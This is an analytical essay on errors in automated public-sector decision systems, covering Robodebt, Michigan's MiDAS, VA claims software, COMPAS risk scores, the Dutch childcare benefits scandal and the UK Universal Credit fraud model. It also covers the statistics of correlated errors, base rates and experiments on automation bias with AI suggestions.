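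This case strongly supports people who blame administration for computer errors. Ministers and officials chose the rule, and they kept it after lawyers and a tribunal had told them it was wrong. A clerk with a calculator could have done the arithmetic. But the software increased the harm, because clerks would have needed a great deal of time to open 433,000 files, and many would have seen at once that the person had not worked in the months in question. The department had used averaging before 2015, but not as the main basis for claims against hundreds of thousands of people.

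The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019. In 2020 it decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averages. In 2021 a court approved a settlement of about $112 million for people who had paid. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and two claimants applied to reopen the case. They alleged that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was.

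Under the new settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026, the government will pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. Many people who repaid money can take $1,750 without proving any loss. Those who never paid can get $1,000 if they show that the debt caused harm. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, in which compensation for psychiatric illness is capped at $50,000. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a debt contributed to the death of someone close to them. About 125,000 claimants have registered, according to SBS. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

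### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and treated the result as fraud. Its system, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), went live in October 2013, and until August 2015 it could accuse people, find against them and penalize them without any official looking at the case.

MiDAS compared claimants' weekly reports with employers' records, which showed wages by quarter. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court gave the claimants' account of the process. The software spread a quarter's wages over all its weeks, then treated it as fraud if a claimant with any earnings that quarter had reported no income for one of those weeks. Someone who worked in January and correctly reported no income in February and March would therefore be flagged. The system then sent a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within ten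 days, or gave an answer the software classed as unsatisfactory, the system made a finding of fraud. Many of these notices went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended.

The rule's other error, besides spreading the wages, was to treat a gap between two records or an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which neither can establish. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment and interest, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

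After claimants sued, the agency re-examined its fraud findings. It began with 22,427 that the software had made alone and found that 93% were wrong. The full review, finished in 2017, covered 62,784 findings from the period. Of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made without human involvement, 85% were wrong. Officials had played some part in the other 22,589, and they made or let through roughly 10,000 false findings, or 44%. The difference between the two rates doesn't reliably measure the effect of human review, because the agency did not assign cases to officials at random.

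The agency refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. Later that year the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*.

### Death benefits for veterans' families

A case at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is much milder, and the department's inspector general has measured it more carefully. Since 2020 the VA has used software to decide some claims for a monthly benefit paid to the survivors of veterans who died because of their military service. The software extracts data from scanned forms and death certificates and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets all of them, the software can grant the benefit, authorise the payment and write the letter without human involvement. It cannot refuse claims, and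 sends any it cannot grant to staff.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimates that the software granted about 8,100 claims between September 2023 and August 2024. At least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural deficiency, although the evidence supported the grant for most of the claims. A typical decision listed only the death certificate as evidence and left out other documents, such as those showing that the claimant was the surviving spouse. At least 7,000 letters omitted findings in the survivor's favour, which bind the department if it looks at the claim again. About 6,500 internal summary sheets merely had items in the wrong order.

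Errors that changed a payment were far rarer. The inspectors found nine in a sample of 160 decisions and concluded that at least 2% of all the grants had led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. Their central estimate was 418 decisions, or about 5%, but they chose to report the lower limit because they had found only nine cases. Some of these survivors received too much and others too little. The software could only grant claims, but it could still underpay people by setting the wrong start date or leaving out an allowance for a caregiver.

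All 160 decisions in the sample broke the same requirement to list the evidence. Unrelated human mistakes would almost never produce that result, though people can share a bad habit too. The department's manual required a long explanation of each decision, but staff told the inspectors that claims processors in the field often wrote the short version, as the software did.

The department disputes part of this, saying that the automated decisions comply with all legal requirements and that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings. But its own pension staff had earlier agreed with the inspectors about the missing findings and the evidence lists. In July, Thomas (2026), chief scientist of Congress's audit office, repeated the inspectors' conclusions in testimony to Congress titled *VA Disability Benefits*.

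### The dispute over the VA's other claims

A separate, larger argument is about disability claims. For these claims, the VA uses a tool called Automated Decision Support, which searches a veteran's file for relevant evidence and shows the claims processor which conditions for a benefit appear to be met. The department's acting deputy chief information officer said in July that a trained employee decides every disability claim, FedScoop reports. This doesn't contradict the fully automated grants to survivors, because survivors claim a different benefit.

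*Automating The Backlog* (2025) reports that a 2023 inspector general's review found errors in the tool's automated extraction of medical evidence in about 27% of the records examined. The review, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), notes that the tool's summary did not cover every source of medical information, so staff still had to search the file. The department has since changed the tool, and the inspectors accepted its progress in December 2025. A former claims rater told The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the military, that the tool had made him faster, but that he often had to find what it had missed.

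At a congressional hearing in April 2026 the two sides used different accuracy rates. Officials cited more than 94%, the highest in two years. A Democratic congressman, Tim Kennedy, answered that the rate was only 83.31%, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). Both figures came from the department. The first is the share of individual medical issues that staff decided correctly, and the second is the share of whole claims with no mistake in them. They fit together easily. If a claim contains three issues and each has an independent 94% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is

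0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.83.

The department prefers the first figure because it shows where the mistakes are. For a veteran with several conditions, the second figure is closer to the chance that the whole decision is correct.

Neither figure shows whether automation is to blame, because neither separates claims that went through the tool from claims that did not. Accuracy by issue was about 97% in early 2022, before the department hired 10,000 new staff to handle a surge of claims, and their inexperience may explain much of the later fall to 90%. Accuracy then recovered while automation was expanding. But Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, reports that employees complain the tool's mistakes can lead to errors, delays and refusals.

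*The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) describes an Army veteran, Paul Rushing, whose refusal letter cited a medical opinion his doctor had never given and conditions he did not have. Rushing suspects that someone pasted in text from another veteran's letter. Katz also reports that pending requests for a second review have doubled since President Trump returned to office. But the department has been deciding claims much faster, which leads to more challenges even if the error rate stays the same. On present evidence, pressure to clear the backlog explains the mistakes at least as well as the software does.

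### Why it matters that errors are shared

Suppose that an agency decides 10,000 cases and that each has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, like unrelated slips by clerks, the agency should expect 200 wrong decisions. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from that average, is

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14,

so the total will nearly always fall between about 160 and 240. Now suppose that one rule decides all the cases, and that there is a 2% chance that the rule is wrong for everyone. The average is still 200, but the agency will never see 200 errors. It will see either none or 10,000, and the standard deviation is 1,400.

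Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes, since even averaging gives steady earners the right answer. If *ρ* is the correlation between the errors in any two cases, the standard deviation for *N* cases with an error rate of *p* is

√(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)).

With *ρ* at 0.01, it comes to about 141 in this example, ten times the figure for independent errors. Even a slight tendency for cases to go wrong together makes the total much harder to predict.

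Wrong decisions probably do more harm when many happen at once. If each did the same harm, the average number of errors would be a reasonable measure over many programs and years. A tribunal with the staff to hear 200 appeals can correct 200 errors, but if 10,000 people need its help, most of them will wait for years. A good record is also less reassuring when one rule decides every case. An agency whose rule has a 2% chance of being wrong for everyone will have no errors to report 98% of the time, and it will then look safer than an agency whose clerks make 200 mistakes.

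Errors that come from a shared rule are easier to find, at least in principle. If a reviewer checks 50 of the 10,000 decisions and the errors are independent, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and she can correct only the ones she finds. If the rule is wrong for everyone, a single case is enough to reveal the error, provided she compares that case with the law. If she checks only whether the software followed its instructions, she will approve all 50.

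The VA's quality reviewers had a separate checklist for automated death benefits. It covered whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the benefit, but not most of what the law requires in the decision and the letter. The department said the checklists for manual claims are meant to catch variation in how people decide cases, which automation doesn't have. That justifies checking fewer automated cases, but reviewers still need to check the rule itself.

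### Can an agency repair them all at once?

Defenders of automation argue that a shared error is better than many separate ones, because one correction to the software fixes every future case and a search of the records identifies everyone already harmed. Neither would work for 10,000 unrelated misreadings. Robodebt partly supports this argument. Once the government gave in, it could stop the averaging, identify the debts that depended on it and reduce them to zero as a group.

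Officials took a long time to concede that averaging was unlawful, even though they had legal advice against it before the first debt went out. An agency loses little by conceding an appeal when a clerk has misread one file, but conceding this error meant giving up a large part of the promised savings and owing refunds to hundreds of thousands of people. A shared error can therefore be technically easy to fix but very unattractive to admit, and the agency that made it usually decides whether to admit it.

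The VA's missing evidence lists were much less embarrassing, but they lasted longer. An analyst reported the fault in April 2020. The pension service concluded that the decision and the letter together met the legal duty, and the report was closed the same month. Inspectors found similar faults when they checked 20 more decisions from September and October 2025. The department then planned to fix them after moving to a new platform, with a target of 31 October 2026. It acted faster on its manual's requirement for long explanations, which it deleted in March 2025, the month the inspectors presented their findings. The inspectors agreed that a short explanation is often enough, but noted that the software cannot identify cases that need more.

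Even a willing agency can't always undo the damage in bulk. Michigan knew which fraud findings MiDAS had made, but some of the accused had broken the rules, so the agency had to review the findings to decide which to reverse. Cancelling a debt also doesn't help someone who has already lost a home or become ill because of it, so the Robodebt settlement needs individual assessments that will run into 2028.

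Sometimes the people affected have to discover the fault themselves. The VA is preparing to settle a lawsuit over thousands of appeals it allegedly closed because of a computer error, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs, GAO Warns of Unintended Consequences*. The problem came to light after veterans and their relatives reported that they had filed appeals and heard nothing.

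Robodebt, MiDAS and the VA's software for death benefits all applied fixed rules, which an auditor can read line by line. The VA's tool for disability claims already uses machine learning, according to Government Executive. The department is now exploring generative AI for tasks that include preliminary decisions on these claims. Thomas warns that generative AI's errors may be hard to detect because even its designers may not fully understand how it produces its outputs. A language model can still have a fault that affects many claims, such as a tendency to overlook one kind of medical form, but a programmer may not be able to fix it by correcting a single line of code.

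## Risk scores in sentencing and fraud checks

A risk score will flag some people wrongly even when the tool works as intended on accurate records, because the score describes a group and the official has to decide about one person. These errors can't be fixed as cleanly as Robodebt's false debts, which correcting its rule would have removed.

### How records of other people become a score

Developers start with people whose outcomes they already know, such as 10,000 defendants released some years ago. For each one they record some characteristics, such as age and number of arrests, and whether the police arrested the person again within, say, two years. A program then finds the weights that best fit those outcomes. In a common method, logistic regression, the estimated probability for a new person is

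1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a characteristic, each *b* is its weight, and *a* is a constant. As an invented example, suppose that *a* is −2, each earlier arrest adds 0.3 and being under 25 adds 0.8. Ray, who is 22 and has four earlier arrests, gets a *z* of 0 and a probability of 50%. A 40-year-old with the same record gets 31%. Many tools then convert the probability into a band, such as "high".

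Ray's 50% means that about half the people like him in the records were arrested again. A judge can't tell from it which half he belongs to. It also counts arrests rather than crimes, so it misses offenders whom the police never caught and includes innocent people whom they arrested.

If a clerk enters six arrests for Ray instead of four, his score rises to 65%. Anyone who compares the form with his record can spot this wrong input. Poor calibration is harder to spot, because discovering it takes a study of many cases. A tool is well calibrated if about half the people it scores at 50% are arrested again. If offending has fallen since the developers collected their data, and only 35% of such people are now arrested again, the tool overstates the risk of everyone like Ray even when every entry on the form is right.

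The judge can misread the score even when the input and the calibration are both right. If she concludes that Ray *will* reoffend, she has treated a fact about a group as a fact about him, and no change to the software would correct that mistake.

### *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risks of misconduct before trial, reoffending, and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

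The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge still cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under earlier supervision when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis could see his answers to 21 questions, including one about his 12 earlier arrests, but not how much each answer counted. He appealed, arguing that the secrecy kept him from checking whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took account of his sex.

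In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three of Loomis's arguments. On the secrecy of how COMPAS calculates its scores, the court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers used to calculate his and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. This protects a defendant against a wrong input, at least if he can guess that the input matters, but does little against poorly calibrated scores. Wisconsin had not yet completed a study of whether COMPAS worked on its own population.

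The court allowed judges to consider the scores but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The scores also can't be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings that

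- the company has kept the weighting of factors secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample that nobody has checked against Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
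- its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply. A judge may use the score to help decide whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but not whether to send them to prison. The two decisions are hard to separate because an offender who can't live safely under supervision will usually go to prison. The warnings also include no guidance on how far to discount a score of nine.

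The warning about minorities refers partly to a dispute over data from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high-risk than white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims can be true, because if the police rearrest a larger share of one group, a well-calibrated tool will rate more of its members as high-risk, and these will usually include more people who are never arrested again.

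Nobody showed that Loomis's scores were false or that they lengthened his sentence. The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without them, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had not mentioned COMPAS. The case is therefore better evidence about what defendants can find out than about how much harm false scores do.

### Wrong scores in New York parole cases

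According to a 2017 article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because COMPAS gave him a high risk score. He discovered that one of the answers used to calculate the score was wrong. But he didn't know how the answers were weighted, so he couldn't show how much the mistake had raised his score, and he went before the board again with the score unchanged. The board released him anyway in 2017. He had no way to find out whether the mistake had kept him in prison for months longer.

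Another New York prisoner had an easier error to prove, because anyone could find it by comparing the COMPAS scores with what officials had reported. According to a court ruling published by FindLaw, the parole board's appeals unit upheld a refusal of parole after stating that the prisoner scored "high" for history of violence and risk of absconding. COMPAS had rated both "medium". The state conceded the mistake, and the court said the case needed a proper review.

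### Risk tools in England and Wales

Since 2002, probation officers in England and Wales have used the Offender Assessment System, or OASys. It combines a structured assessment of the offender's problems with a statistical prediction based on national reoffending data. Pre-sentence reports to judges can include the results. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) states that OASys does not use AI. It also cites 2024 research that found an example of the calibration problem: OASys's predictors need revalidation as patterns of offending change.

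The Ministry of Justice planned to replace OASys during 2026 with a system called Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths. The new system will also draw on reoffending statistics, so its scores will still describe groups, but the ministry expects it to support more use of AI. The Independent Sentencing Review of 2025 proposed AI tools to help decide who is suitable for a community sentence, using data such as behaviour and past compliance. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues note that the Sentencing Act 2026 increases the use of these sentences. If courts follow the review's proposal, scores could keep more offenders out of prison, but a false positive could send others there.

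### Errors that nobody can observe

Suppose a hundred people score 50%, as Ray did, and judges jail them all. If the tool is well calibrated, about 50 of them would not have been arrested again, but none can prove he is one of the 50, so the records will show no mistakes. If the judges instead release all hundred, about 50 will be arrested again, and each of those releases will look like a mistake. Judges who learn only from the mistakes they can see will therefore become stricter.

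Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Outcomes are known only for people whom officials released, and they are not a fair sample, because a parole board may have seen something reassuring in them that is not in the data. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* describes a partial remedy. The researchers trained a model on people paroled in New York between 2012 and 2015 and tested it on people who had been refused parole but left prison later, when their sentences expired. Those people were older by then, and prison may have changed them for better or worse. The test can still give a rough idea of how many refusals were unnecessary, but it cannot show which ones.

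Even releasing Ray wouldn't show whether his 50% score was right. If the score is accurate, about half the people who get it will go two years without an arrest, and Ray could be one of them.

Benefit agencies are in a better position to measure errors, because they can investigate a random sample of claims, including those the software passed. They can then estimate how often the tool flags honest claims and how often it passes fraudulent ones, provided that investigators can tell the two apart.

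### Why most people flagged may be innocent

Suppose that 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1% of them, or 1,000, commit fraud. A tool catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags only 5% of the honest claimants. It will flag

- 900 of the 1,000 fraudsters, and
- 4,950 of the 99,000 honest claimants.

In total, the tool flags 5,850 people, of whom only 900, or about 15%, are guilty. The other 85% or so are honest, even though the tool wrongly flags only 5% of honest claimants. An official who hears the 5% figure may mistake it for the share of flagged claimants who are honest, and so think that a flagged claimant is 95% likely to be a fraudster.

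In general, if a share *f* of claimants are fraudsters, and the tool flags a share *d* of them and a share *w* of the honest claimants, the chance that a flagged person is guilty is

*f* × *d* / (*f* × *d* + (1 − *f*) × *w*).

The result depends heavily on *f*, the base rate. If 10% of claimants were fraudsters, the same tool would flag 9,000 of them and 4,500 honest people, so two-thirds of its flags would be right. A tool can therefore do well in a trial on suspicious files, where fraud is more common, and badly on the whole population.

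Real base rates are hard to establish. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts fraud at 6.8% of spending on Universal Credit in 2025–26, but the share of claimants who commit fraud could be higher or lower. The department also reviews existing claims that it considers at risk of being wrong. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, fewer than the department expected. Four in five people under review therefore had a correct claim, and some of the others had made an honest mistake.

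The department had completed 1.15 million of these reviews by March 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect the reviews to reach millions of claimants in the coming years. The model that the department is now testing would choose which claimants to review, so the share of its flags that are correct matters.

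### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a benefit towards childcare costs in advance and settles the final amount later. From 2013, it used a risk model to score applications, and staff manually checked those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority stopped using that input in 2018, and the Dutch data protection regulator later found its use unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International investigated the model in 2021 and reported that the staff doing the checks were not told why an application had scored high.

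The model influenced whom the authority checked, but the law and the officials who applied it determined the consequences for families. The authority read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share could have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often on weak grounds, and then refused them an affordable repayment plan. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros and lost their homes.

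Some of the worst treatment didn't depend on a score. In 2014 officials stopped the benefits of roughly 300 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, but there seems to be no reliable count of how many of them the model had selected.

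The all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined people if the authority had selected them without a model. Under a proportionate rule, an honest parent who was wrongly flagged would usually have faced some paperwork or a small repayment. So the law and the officials are mostly to blame for how severe the harm was. The model is also partly to blame for who was harmed, because it directed more checks at people without Dutch nationality.

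The all-or-nothing rule also made the model's mistakes harder to see. An honest parent with a missing receipt could be recorded as not entitled to the benefit. Anyone who judged the model by those records would have counted flagging her as correct, and a model trained on them could learn to flag more people like her.

### The Universal Credit model

New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment arrives. In about 18 months up to the end of 2019, the Department for Work and Pensions detected roughly 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests. It has since introduced several controls, including a machine-learning model. The department's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, explains that developers trained the model on the outcomes of past requests to estimate the probability that a new one is fraudulent. Staff examine each high-risk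 request and decide whether to pay. To limit bias, the department doesn't show them the score or tell them that the model referred the request.

In October 2026 a minister told Parliament that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The advances model is consistent with that statement, because it sends requests to staff who decide on payment.

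The Department for Work and Pensions also published a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which found the model 2.9 times better at identifying fraud than a random sample. The department describes the sample as high-risk and low-risk requests combined "in equal proportions". This presumably means that it took the same fraction of each group, because if the sample were half high-risk and half low-risk, the model could do at most twice as well.

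We can't work out from the multiple of 2.9 alone how many of the people flagged were honest. The department withholds the number of requests that the model refers, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. It estimates that fraud and error on advances came to between zero and £60 million in 2024–25, or at most 7.5% of the £0.8 billion paid. If a similar share of requests was fraudulent, at most about 22% of the model's flags were right. This is crude, because 7.5% is a share of money and leaves out fraud that the controls stopped. But more than 17% of requests would have to be fraudulent for even half of the flags to be right.

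The assessment compares groups by how likely the model was to flag a request and how likely staff were to refuse a flagged request. The department counts such a refusal as a correct flag.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
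| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 times | 0.23 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |

The figure of 49 concerns only 0.1% of the requests. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more serious, because the model flagged them nearly three times as often and was right much less often. The department admitted that the model was not working as well as expected for the older groups and promised to retrain it.

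It overrated the model's performance on couples. It called their result consistent, and therefore good, because both figures are below one. But the model flagged couples almost as often as single people, and its flags on couples were correct only about a quarter as often. If 20% of its flags on single people were correct, fewer than 5% of its flags on couples were.

The pattern for non-UK nationals resembles the one in the argument over COMPAS. A flag was about as likely to be correct for them as for British claimants, but the model flagged them more than twice as often, so it must also have caused more than twice as many false alarms per request. The IMA, which monitors the rights of European citizens in Britain, says in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it is satisfied, based on evidence it cannot publish, that nationality is not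 a risk factor in the model. Even if that's right, the model could use other information that differs between British and foreign claimants.

In all these figures, a refusal by staff counts as proof of fraud. If an official wrongly refuses an honest person, the department treats the flag as correct, and the mistake may enter the data for the next version of the model.

The harm from a false flag seems small in most cases. When staff approve a flagged request, the delay is typically one day, and people they refuse can apply again. But the benefits are small too. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, says in the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals. In *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) calculates that this is less than 0.2% of advances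 a year, and reports that the department did not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost.

### The case for scores

Defenders of risk scores compare them with what officials would otherwise do. A tool gives the same score to two people with the same answers, whereas two judges may see the same defendant differently. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin made a similar argument when it pointed out that judges had often decided on treatment and length of supervision by intuition, without tested facts.

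Scores can also help prisoners. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) examined New York parole hearings and found that the board sometimes refused people with low COMPAS scores. In 90% of the sampled interviews, the original crime, which no prisoner can change, was at least part of the reason for refusal. The board might have released more prisoners with low scores if it had given the scores more weight.

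One reply is that a consistent tool can still be inaccurate. If it overstates the risk of young men, it will do so in every courtroom that uses it, while a defendant who faces a harsh judge may hope for a milder one on appeal. The scores may also be inconsistent, because a person has to conduct the interview and fill in the form. A 2007 review for California's prison service found no sound evidence that different evaluators would rate the same person alike on COMPAS, although a later study for the same service judged the tool reliable. And a parole board that refuses to release a low-risk murderer may have judged his risk correctly but think he hasn't served enough time for his crime, which COMPAS was not built to assess.

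The defence is stronger for fraud checks. In the example above, an agency using random checks would have to investigate 90,000 people, 89,100 of them honest, to find 900 fraudsters. With the tool, it investigates 4,950 honest people to find the same number. Anyone who objects to these false positives needs to explain why the agency should investigate many more honest people at random or let more fraud go. But the argument assumes that a flag leads only to a fair check. With the same tool, the Dutch tax authority could still have ruined many of the 4,950, because it treated a missing receipt as a reason to reclaim the entire benefit.

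## Automation bias and whether officials catch the errors

When critics attack their software, agencies often point to the official who checks its output, as British ministers did over the asylum summaries. That check is only fair if the official can tell when the software is wrong, and whether it protects anyone depends on how officials respond to the errors.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) follows earlier researchers in dividing mistakes from automation bias, or undue deference to software, into two kinds. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong output, as Dana's caseworker does when she adds the brother's wage to the household income. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the software didn't prompt them. Suppose the half-page also doesn't mention that Dana's son is disabled, which would entitle her to more money. If the caseworker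 then doesn't award it, she has made an error of omission. Errors of omission are probably harder to avoid, because a false statement at least gives the caseworker something to check.

The idea of automation bias comes from research on aircraft cockpits and control rooms. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was usually right. When it failed to flag an event, students who had the computer missed the event more often than students who had only the instruments. When it recommended the wrong action, many followed it, even though it contradicted their training and the instruments, which were always right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites later evidence of the same bias in work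 with AI, including medical diagnosis.

The cockpit studies established that automation bias exists, but we can't use them to estimate how large it is in a benefits office, because a pilot can read a dial in a second while a caseworker may need half an hour to read a transcript.

### Other reasons for accepting a wrong output

An official who accepts a false output isn't necessarily biased. Suppose a tool is right 97% of the time and checking one statement takes ten minutes. A caseworker who accepts ordinary-looking statements without checking them will sometimes be wrong, just as people who rely on a train timetable sometimes are. Her trust becomes bias if she accepts a statement despite having evidence against it, such as remembering Dana say she lives alone with her son.

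She may also lack time. With forty files to clear by Friday, she would skim the half-page even if a colleague had written it. More time would fix that, but not necessarily a habit of deferring to the computer.

Or she may feel pressure to agree. She may know that the half-page is wrong but pass it on anyway, because correcting it requires a form and a supervisor's signature, and she expects to take the blame if she overrules the software and turns out to be mistaken.

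An agency's records will look the same whether an official accepted a false output because of automation bias, ignorance or haste. An experiment can separate some of these causes by comparing people who saw a false output with people who had the same task and time but no output. The difference between the groups is the effect of the output. A researcher who only counts how many false outputs people accept will mix automation bias with the other causes.

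### What people do with wrong suggestions

Bengio and colleagues illustrate automation bias with a randomised experiment on 2,784 people, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited Americans through a website for paid online tasks and had them check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, with errors modelled on those that language models had made in the same task. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, of which four were wrong. Accepting every figure would have given a score of three out of seven, or 43%. The participants averaged 66% to 68%.

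How many errors they caught depended on the type. They caught 82% of those with a misspelt number, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong place in the table. They caught only 31% when the figure broke one of the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although the rules were shown at the bottom of every screen. If officials are similar, Dana's caseworker is much more likely to notice a mistyped wage than one that shouldn't count under the benefit rules.

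The researchers also required half of the participants to correct any figure they rejected. These people rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors (the result that Bengio and colleagues report) but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy did not fall. The extra work seems to have discouraged them from rejecting figures in general, whether the figures were wrong or correct. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Among those who had answered an earlier survey about AI, sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts.

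Everyone in this experiment saw a suggestion, so no group read the tables unaided. We therefore can't tell how many errors people missed because they deferred to the AI and how many because they didn't understand emissions accounting. The low score on rule-based errors seems to be at least partly due to confusion. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Only 21% of people got it right, and the rest rejected the correct figure, which is the opposite of automation bias.

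*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles that does have the missing comparison group. The caseworkers came from non-profit organisations that help applicants with food stamps and other benefits, but they don't decide claims. They had four years of experience on average. The researchers asked each of them 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules, based on errors common in real cases. A control group of 31 answered without suggestions, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had written the correct and incorrect suggestions into the test in advance, so they could set each chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

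On average, the suggestions helped a lot. The control group got 49% of the questions right, and the caseworkers with a chatbot got 70%. Even those with the worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, reached 57%. But these averages don't show what happened when a suggestion was wrong, which the researchers examined using the 35 questions where at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

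| Questions | Right answers with no suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | With a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 29.7% | 85.4% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% |
| All 35 | 38% | 18.5% | 72.9% |

On the easy questions, a wrong suggestion reduced the number of right answers by about 60%. Ignorance can't explain this, because most caseworkers in the control group knew the answers. Haste can't explain it either, because both groups took a little under 40 seconds per question. On hard questions, wrong suggestions lowered caseworkers' accuracy to below the 20% to 25% expected from guessing.

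The figure for easy questions is less reliable than it looks, because it rests on only four questions and the researchers sorted questions by difficulty after the trial, according to how well the control group had done. Some questions probably counted as easy because a few people in that group had guessed well, which would exaggerate the drop. The eleven medium questions also show a large drop, so the sorting alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

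We can use the table to estimate how accurate a chatbot must be to do more good than harm. If it is right on a share *q* of the easy questions, caseworkers will get

85.4% × *q* + 29.7% × (1 − *q*)

of them right. This exceeds the 75% that they manage alone only if *q* is above about 81%. For hard questions the same calculation gives 17%. A mediocre chatbot can therefore help with obscure rules while making caseworkers worse at routine ones. The real chatbot that inspired the trial got between 76% and 82% of the questions in each test right, though it may well do better than that on easy ones.

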